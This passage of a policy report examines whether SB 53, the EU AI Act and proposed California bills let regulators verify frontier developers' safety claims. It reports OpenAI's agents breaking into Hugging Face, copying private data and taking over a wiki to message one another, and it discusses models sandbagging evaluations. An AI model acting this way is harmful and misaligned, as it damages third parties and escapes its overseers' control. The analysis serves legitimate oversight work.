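Even if the attack was reportable, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell California about it before announcing it in a blog post. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after the post. The report could also have been very short, since SB 53 requires only basic facts and why the incident qualifies.

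An earlier report might have been much more useful. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack, if that behaviour was a critical safety incident and the team's observation counted as discovery. Both conditions are doubtful, the first because the early behaviour was weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the attack. As for the second, OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. SB 53 does not specify whether a company discovers an incident when one team sees it or only when someone recognises what it means.

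METR also did not determine what OpenAI knew in May. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it cannot establish when the 15 days would have started.

California received information about the incidents outside the reporting duty. Snow told legislators that the state's knowledge came from "voluntary public disclosure" and that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED does not identify them. After the incidents, Cal OES's cybersecurity centre began briefing developers on their duties under SB 53.

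### Serious incidents under the EU rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, although the Act's definition does not mention cyberattacks.

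The Code sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the incident led to | First report due within | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Probably not |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes |
| A death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Possibly, if the private data that agents obtained included personal data |

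The EU's definition fits this incident much better than California's because agents broke into another company's production systems, which is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. As a signatory, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to send a first report.

OpenAI's best objection would be that the Act did not cover the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI was selling Sol in the EU at the time, it would struggle to argue that the Act did not cover Sol's part in the attack.

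### How the EU found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a corporate blog post". 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The complaint does not show that OpenAI broke a deadline. The company published its post the day after it connected the attack to its tests, when it still had four days left under the Code. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI then sent the AI Office a report on Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report when OpenAI published the post.

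The Commission has confirmed only one report, about a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents took over the wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

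Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. If OpenAI reported promptly, the Commission may have known before the public did, and the duty would have worked as intended. If OpenAI waited until the researchers had published, officials learned little from the report that they could not have read in the news.

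It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. The agents stole nothing, and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so the takeover does not clearly match any row of the table. OpenAI may have reported it voluntarily or to be safe. The company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, and it promised to publish its own disclosure framework.

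The Commission seems to expect more detail than SB 53 requires. It published a template for these reports in November 2025, and Regnier said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. On 11 September, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, as Cornelißen notes, researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI's agents, on the software library RubyGems in May, so the public again learned of an incident from outsiders months after it happened.

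### What the attack says about confidential summaries

The internal-use summaries that large developers send Cal OES are separate from incident reports, and the Hugging Face case is poor evidence of their quality. OpenAI might have described the agents' behaviour in May in a summary or omitted it. Even if Cal OES read a detailed warning in June, it could still have learned of the attack itself from a blog post in July.

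At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the state's portal, which receives both kinds of filing. He described the state's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether any company had filed anything. She had said earlier that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena identify a weakness that could affect the summaries. If a company must report only when it does a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. They recommend regular reports on non-public models, with minimum requirements, and powers for agencies to investigate. They do not claim that OpenAI or any other developer has cut back its assessments for this reason.

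### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

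A monitoring duty would help where a wider definition of an incident could not, because OpenAI did not realise what its agents were doing until after the attack. But OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and might cover Anthropic's three cases. It probably would not cover the takeover of the wiki, because there is no sign that the agents obtained anything confidential. It would also exclude the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, which involved no third party, and the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

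## Do these duties let regulators verify what developers say?

The AI Office has most of the powers it would need to check a developer's assessment of a model on sale in Europe, but it may lack authority over a model the developer never releases. California has very few such powers. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of either regulator checking a capability assessment against the evidence behind it.

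### Five conditions for verification

Suppose a developer reports that its in-house coding agent passed a set of sabotage tests. To verify this, a regulator must be able to:

1. see the underlying records, such as the test logs and the full assessment;
2. rerun the tests on the same model, or watch the company run them;
3. notice what the company left out;
4. draw on enough expertise to judge the evidence;
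5. impose a cost on the company if the report is false.

Meeting only some of these conditions may not be enough. For example, officials who can read the logs but don't know what a demanding sabotage test looks like may accept an easy one.

The table rates each regulator's powers over a model that the company both sells and uses. "Strong" means the regulator can meet the condition on its own initiative, "partial" that it can do so in some cases, and "weak" that it would depend on luck or another law.

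| Condition | California: on paper | California: used so far | EU: on paper | EU: used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the records | Weak | Once, under other law | Strong | Requests sent in August 2026 |
| Rerun or observe the tests | None | No | Strong | No known case |
| Notice omissions | Weak | Once, through a subpoena | Partial | No known case |
| Judge the evidence | Weak | No known case | Partial | No known case |
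| Impose a cost | Partial | No known SB 53 penalty | Strong | No known fine |

### Records and tests

Cal OES cannot demand the assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General can subpoena it under other California law, as in the OpenAI investigation, but would probably need a reason for suspicion first. The AI Office can request records without such a reason. In August it asked some developers about safety, but it has not published the questions or answers, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for test records.

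Regulators may not receive records even when they have a clear right to them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about the agency's own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor requested data, the agency failed to provide complete, credible answers on time, which hampered later audits.

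California scores "none" on testing because SB 53 gives officials no access to developers' models. The European Commission can demand as much access as a developer's employees have, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

It can also be hard to test the same model that the company tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers sometimes update a model partway through an outside evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. It also reports that some switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded and don't tell the evaluators. The Commission could reduce these problems by specifying the version it wants in its formal decision. California has no such option, and SB 53 does not require a company to preserve old versions of an in-house model. If staff fine-tune a model every week, the version described in a March summary may no longer exist in June.

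### Omissions, expertise and cost

An official can notice a missing test only by comparing the filing with another source. SB 53 doesn't prescribe what the internal-use summary must contain, so Cal OES has to compare it with the tests the company promised in its framework. The only known case in which California found a possible omission involved public statements, not a summary. If the state's account is right, its subpoena revealed that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only a minority of its incidents.

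The AI Office can compare a company's Framework with its Model Report, which must include all relevant results. The rating is only partial because these documents come from companies that signed the Code of Practice, and each company decides which results are relevant.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no dedicated regulator and spreads its functions across existing bodies. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a specialist agency, the Board of Frontier Models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cal OES is acquiring some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, now works there. But Cal OES has not said whether anyone analyses the summaries.

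The AI Office gets a partial rating because it can call on its scientific panel and outside experts, but its own small team would struggle to examine several frontier models at once.

Developers can be penalised for false statements under both laws. California's rating is only partial because its penalties are small and the Attorney General must win in court to impose them. The European Commission can impose a much larger fine without going to court.

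California's ratings stay the same for a model that the company never sells, because SB 53 expressly covers internal use. The EU's ratings for records, tests, omissions and cost become uncertain, because the company could argue that the AI Act does not cover the model. For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, California would receive a statement that it could not check, while the AI Office would have the tools to check a statement but might not receive one or have the right to ask for it.

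### The case for disclosure without inspection

Supporters of SB 53 argue that requiring a written statement can make a company more careful even if no official inspects the evidence. A company that says nothing about sabotage has made no claim to disprove. Once it tells Cal OES that its monitoring works, the Attorney General can sue if that claim proves misleading, even if the evidence emerges years later in an unrelated case. So an executive who must approve the statement has a reason to ask how the company tested the monitoring.

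Developers must also keep the commitments in their frameworks. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments over GPT-5.3-Codex because those commitments were in writing. Written claims also help employees, because a researcher who can show that a filed statement is false has evidence of a violation, rather than just an opinion that the company's tests are too easy.

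Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability, and expects disclosure to supply the information that later AI policy will need.

Carnegie authors Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasise this second benefit. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 has companies produce evidence now so that legislators can write better laws later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

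If SB 53 is meant to guide the next law, the evidence it produces must be accurate enough to do so, even if some false statements go undetected. Legislators who see a run of reassuring but incomplete summaries could conclude that in-house models need no further rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step that should lead to "a robust verification ecosystem".

Outsiders have already used public documents to find problems, as in METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and Zinner's comparison of the company's prospectuses. Nobody outside government can check a confidential internal-use summary this way, so the argument for disclosure is stronger for the published framework than for the summary.

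### The case against relying on disclosure

A penalty deters a company only as much as the company expects to be caught. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-20 chance that California will discover and prove a false statement in a summary. At the maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected penalty is $50,000. At October's list prices, two days of AI use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile cost about the same. Bad publicity could cost the company far more, but only if the false statement is discovered.

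ARI predicts that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state would enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". California's suit against OpenAI partly fits this prediction, because it followed a widely reported cyberattack.

ARI's other objection, which would hold even if every summary were true, is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and verifying that statement would not make the public safer. A company can also choose easy tests or set a threshold so high that its models never reach it. ARI points out that if an assessment reveals a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not itself require the company to reduce it.

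ARI wants a federal law that lets an agency set and update standards and respond to emergencies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General some rulemaking power, according to FPF, but the final law has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature instead.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar complaint. It credits OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing the summer's incidents, but objects that the companies still evaluate their own safety and decide which failures matter. Outsiders then have no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

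These criticisms are strongest against the claim that SB 53 verifies anything by itself. The law still has some value, because without a framework or a summary, California would have even less to compare with the facts after an incident.

### What business critics object to

Companies and business groups worry more about the burden of disclosure than about its weakness as a check, as the Chamber of Commerce's objections to quarterly summaries showed. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Having to describe the same tests differently for several governments may take safety staff away from testing.

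This objection has limited force against the internal-use summary, because the company has already done the assessment and largely decides how much to write. It is a stronger objection to inspection. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for wider access but acknowledges the risks. An evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety filters to plan a cyberattack.

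Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, background checks, supervised reading rooms and records of what each visitor opens. These measures take staff time, and some of the newer technical methods for protecting secrets are still too slow for very large models. These drawbacks are a reason to design inspections carefully, but they don't make a summary easier to verify.

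### Employees as a check

A company's own safety staff can meet several of the conditions that Cal OES cannot, because they can see the logs, use the model and recognise a weak test. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and public information-sharing as the key ways to make AI companies more transparent.

SB 53 gives safety employees special protection when they report violations. It also protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not use a contract to prevent these reports and must inform safety employees of their rights. A large developer must also give monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports a concern through its anonymous internal channel.

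Late amendments to the bill weakened safeguards that critics had sought, as Winshell reported. Employees outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks state or federal law. Since a false or missing summary can violate SB 53, this law should protect a product engineer who reports one. The narrow definition in SB 53 matters more when the employee sees a danger but no violation:

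| Who makes the report | The company filed a false summary | A model is dangerous, but the company has broken no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety employee | SB 53 and the general law | SB 53 |
| Other employee | The general law | No clear protection |
| Contractor or outside tester | No clear protection | No clear protection |

Employees also need to know what the company told the state. A researcher might run a test that fails and never see the summary that leaves it out, and the lawyer who writes the summary might not know about the test. SB 53 does not require a company to show its summaries to the safety staff whose work they describe. Employees can much more easily notice when the company breaks a promise in its framework, because the framework is public.

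The EU's AI Office has opened its own whistleblower channel, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. If a company dismisses someone who made a protected report, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. This helps people who report on in-house models, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those models.

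However, the directive may not protect employees in California, because member states put it into effect through their own laws, which may not govern employment contracts there. If an engineer in San Francisco told the AI Office that a Model Report was false, California's general law might not help either, because it covers violations of state and federal law, not EU law. The engineer would be safer if the same false claim also appeared in a document that SB 53 requires and the engineer reported it to the Attorney General. The Code of Practice lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks as a sign of a healthy company culture, but this protects them much less than a right to sue would.

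### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Outside evaluators could supply the expertise that regulators lack, but most depend on the companies they evaluate. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and which results become public. Some companies commission and pay an evaluator, which creates a conflict of interest. Others invite one in without paying, but that evaluator can still face limits on what it may report.

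Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, describes how relying on developers for access and contracts might affect evaluators' findings. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were avoiding saying to keep their access and contracts. This is a second-hand account from a legislator who has written bills on the subject, and it doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator suppressed, though an evaluator would have little reason to publicise such a case.

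METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI in a less obvious way. It used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Free credits are not a fee, and METR's report contained plenty that was unwelcome to OpenAI. But an investigator with no other source of credits could not have done the same work without OpenAI's help, and a model might overlook misconduct by another model in its family.

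Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence".

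Another person told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A plausible example is a training method that makes a model much better at AI research, which the company has good reason to redact even though the public has good reason to want it. A regulator bound by confidentiality could receive the unredacted version, but SB 53 does not require a company to send Cal OES an evaluator's report on an in-house model.

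Evaluators may also share too many assumptions with the developers they evaluate. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social networks and think about AI risk in similar ways. The few people with enough expertise also move between roles. Since working on the Carnegie study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has joined OpenAI.

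*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI catastrophes. Such ties could influence which dangers an evaluator looks for, though they don't make its test results wrong. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the focus on catastrophe already leads evaluators to neglect more common harms. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the debate, because they work for evaluation organisations that could gain from a broader market.

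Many evaluators want stricter rules for their own field. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asks companies for versions of a model without safety filters and discloses which versions it could test. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote to define the minimum conditions for their work. Such a standard lets readers see an evaluation's limits, but it can't make a company grant more access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover or what companies should do with the results.

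### What access do evaluators get?

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which lets them give a model tasks and read its answers but not examine how it works inside. Evaluators often receive little technical information, much of which they cannot verify, and have days rather than weeks to work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the Code of Practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

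These limits can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacked the ability, refused or deliberately underperformed. Testing a version without safety filters would help rule out refusal. The model's written reasoning might reveal deliberate underperformance, and access to its internal activity would allow a more thorough search for hidden abilities. With more time, evaluators can also repeat tests to avoid reporting an ability that the model doesn't reliably have.

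Charnock and colleagues drew on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research papers and discussions with experts. Their study can't show how often each kind of access occurs, and companies may grant access that they don't disclose. They also note that access has improved somewhat, as recent evaluators have had more time and have been able to read models' reasoning. But a 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that developers also limit information about their models' effects on society.

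The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
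| 3 | Full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information | A much more capable model, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They think these levels correspond to what the Code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The AI Office has not adopted the scale, so a company could offer the lowest level for a major new model and argue that this was appropriate.

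The EU's own evaluators should get more access. In April 2026, while the Commission was still drafting its procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that black-box access makes an evaluation less rigorous and harder for others to trust. The final rules allow the Commission much deeper access than that.

Companies can also choose the kind of outside review they get. OpenAI describes three: independent testing of the model, review of OpenAI's methods, and trials in which specialists use the model on real tasks from their fields. A methods review can show that a test was too easy, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI ran the test as described or reported every result. A regulator who reads only that "independent experts assessed the model" could not tell which kind of review took place.

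When a large developer releases a model, California requires it to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but this does not apply to models used only in-house. METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that outsiders can test in-house models. But the four companies had agreed to give METR access, and SB 53 would not have required them to tell Cal OES if they had refused.

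## Which stronger checks have been enacted or proposed?

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on who may evaluate AI developers, but neither requires frontier developers to give evaluators access. A bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December would require it. For now, California cannot test a model without the developer's consent, while the EU's AI Office can if the AI Act covers the model.

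| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What an outsider could check | Compulsory for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, on independent verification organisations | Enacted, not yet operating | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No |
| AB 1405, on AI auditors | Enacted, not yet operating | Compliance with state law | Only where another law requires an audit |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws | Enacted | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
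| State report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Models at every stage, from training to deployment | Would be |
| AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Bill | A large developer's in-house models, through evaluators the state assigns | Would be |
| SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Bill | How a large developer divides its computing power | Would be |

### Certified evaluators and registered auditors

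SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which are outside bodies with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. California's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

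According to the Governor of California, verification organisations assess models for safety and risk, while auditors assess whether models comply with state law. For example, if a company tested its in-house coding agent for sabotage, an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests promised in its framework. A verification organisation might judge whether those tests were hard enough to reveal anything.

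Neither scheme is operating yet. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to finish its preparations under AB 1405 and begin carrying out the law.

SB 813 mainly helps with expertise, one of the five conditions for verification. A regulator or a company could hire a certified organisation knowing that the state had examined its qualifications. But the certification system described in the order gives these organisations no right to enter a company, and the order raises the question of whether California should amend its laws to require large developers to use them. Until California does so, a developer can decline to hire one, or hire one and refuse to let it read the test logs or rerun the tests.

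AB 1405 has a similar limit. According to a California State Senate analysis of the 2025 version, an auditor must enrol with the state, pay a fee and describe its protocols before it conducts a "covered audit", meaning an audit required by another state law. SB 53 requires no audits, so AB 1405 would not lead to audits of frontier developers unless the Legislature passed a law requiring them.

The registry could still make later audits more trustworthy. Under the 2025 version, the agency would keep the reports it received about an auditor while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterwards, and could share them with other state agencies for enforcement. An auditor that approved a weak assessment in 2028 might therefore be held accountable for it in 2035.

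### The Governor's order and the November report

Newsom signed the executive order on 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Besides setting the two deadlines, it gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult national experts and advise on four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have verification organisations work on site and conduct periodic audits and evaluations;
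- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular independent checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

Independent verification of filings would matter most for the internal-use summary, because nobody outside the government can read it. A verifier with access to both the summary and the full assessment could tell Cal OES whether the company had left out an important result. This would partly address the business groups' concern about leaks, because Cal OES would not need to receive the full assessment.

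The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends compulsory independent testing and verification at all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's summary. This would include models that never reach customers. The report's four expert advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House Chief Digital Officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

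The agency also wants transparency about automated AI research, which SB 53 doesn't mention, and wants the state to be able to limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

If the Legislature adopted all of this, California could meet most of the five conditions. Independent testers would see the evidence and run tests, and minimum standards would give them something to compare a company's tests with. But the recommendations are not binding, and the order could not change SB 53 either. In October, legislators questioned AI company executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). The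 bills followed in December.

### AB 1: assessment before internal use

AB 1 would amend SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) sets out the main changes:

| | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
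| Risk assessment before internal use | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Required |
| Outside evaluators | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 24 hours |
| Imminent risk to life | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert an authority within one hour |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES can issue them |

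The bill would also lower the training threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill. The AI Act presumes systemic risk at the same level, so a developer could use one calculation for both laws.

Unlike SB 53's revenue test, a test based on research spending would cover a company that spends heavily on an in-house model but sells nothing.

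The duty to assess a model before internal use would mean that a company always had an assessment to summarise. A company that finished training a model in January and wanted its staff to start using it that month would have to assess the model's catastrophic risk first. At present, it could wait until a threshold in its own framework required an assessment, which might be weeks later or never.

A company often learns what a model can do by letting its staff work with it, so an assessment on the first day could miss an ability that engineers discover in the third week, or one that appears when they connect the model to new tools. The duty will be much more useful if the company has to repeat the assessment as the model and its uses change.

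### AB 1: evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to invite embedded evaluators, who work inside a company much as its staff do. But a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose them, set their terms and end the arrangement. Under AB 1, the state would assign embedded evaluators to every large frontier developer.

Suppose again that a coding agent failed three of 40 safety tests and the company left the failures out of its summary. An embedded evaluator might have watched the tests, or could compare the logs with the summary. The evaluator could also ask the engineers directly why they had dropped a 41st test, whereas the AI Office can ask them only through the company's representatives under Articles 91 and 92.

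Embedded evaluators could thus help California meet the three conditions on which SB 53 is weakest: seeing the records, observing or rerunning tests, and noticing omissions. How much they helped would depend on their access, since an evaluator who worked in the company's offices but had no account on its test servers would learn little more than a visitor. Evaluators would also need permission to report their findings to Cal OES without the company editing them first.

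Evaluators might also notice incidents sooner. An evaluator who reviewed the logs of OpenAI's agents in May 2026 might have recognised a warning of the attack on Hugging Face. But with so many agents exchanging messages, the evaluator would have needed good software to search the logs, and could easily have missed the warning as well.

### AB 1: incidents and emergency orders

AB 1 would extend the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's losses of control, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. This would settle the dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

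The shorter deadline alone would have made little difference in that case, because OpenAI announced its involvement the day after it traced the attack to its own tests.

A report due within 24 hours will also contain less information than one due within 15 days. A company that has just noticed an intrusion rarely knows its cause, and some early reports will be wrong. That is acceptable if officials treat the report as an early warning and ask for a fuller account later, but Cal OES would need staff available to read it the same day.

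The power to issue emergency orders would let Cal OES act on such a report. It could use an order to contain an incident or to make a company disclose relevant information. Today it has to rely on the company's cooperation or wait for the Attorney General to send a subpoena, so an order could get it the records sooner. But it could use an order only in connection with a critical safety incident, not when an official merely suspected that a routine summary was incomplete.

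### AB 1: recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk

Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Developers would then have to address it in their frameworks, which SB 53 does not require. They would also have to consider the risk before staff used a new model for research, when the information is most useful.

Much depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. California's governor describes it as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". Under that definition, Anthropic could have argued in August 2026 that it was far from recursive self-improvement, because Claude did none of the company's research with full autonomy. Yet by November the company had met its own threshold for AI research, which does not require full autonomy. A definition based on the speed of progress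 would cover this case, but it would be hard to apply, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

AB 1 has a good chance of passing in some form. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also supports new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, including one for a moratorium. But the Legislature had not considered AB 1 by early December, and legislative work starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. In 2025, SB 53 lost its audit requirements and much of its public disclosure in the last weeks before it passed.

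### SB 27: a monthly report on computing power

SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists three reporting categories: reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Cal OES could also cap the computing power developers use to build more capable systems, and delay or limit in-house use of models that automate AI research, after considering less burdensome options.

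The report would help show whether a company's faster progress comes from automation or simply from more computing power, a distinction on which Anthropic's threshold for AI research partly depends. If a company's progress doubled while its research computing stayed level, automation would be a more likely cause, but the evidence would be much weaker if its research computing had doubled too. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice provides the public with regular figures of this kind. The report would not reveal whether a model can do AI research or whether a company's safety tests are any good.

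Computing power is also easier to check than a judgement about risk. An evaluator can compare a company's figures with its server logs, electricity use and bills from cloud providers. SB 27 would therefore nearly meet the conditions on records and omissions, but only for computing power.

Deciding what counts as reducing risk is the difficult part. A company might train a model to monitor its coding agents and then use the same model to speed up its research. It would have a reason to classify all the computing power as risk reduction, because Cal OES could require a minimum share for that purpose. Verifiers would have to examine the work's purpose as well as its electricity use.

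SB 27 targets the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That would produce few enough reports for a small team to verify, but it would leave out a company that was further behind and much less careful.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard as inspired by SB 53. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey compares the three states' laws and finds that they all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

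These shared duties help a regulator notice omissions. If a company described an incident to New York and left it out of a report to California, officials could ask why. But officials can compare reports only if the states can exchange what they receive, and SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES share internal-use summaries. Published frameworks are easier to compare because anyone can read them.

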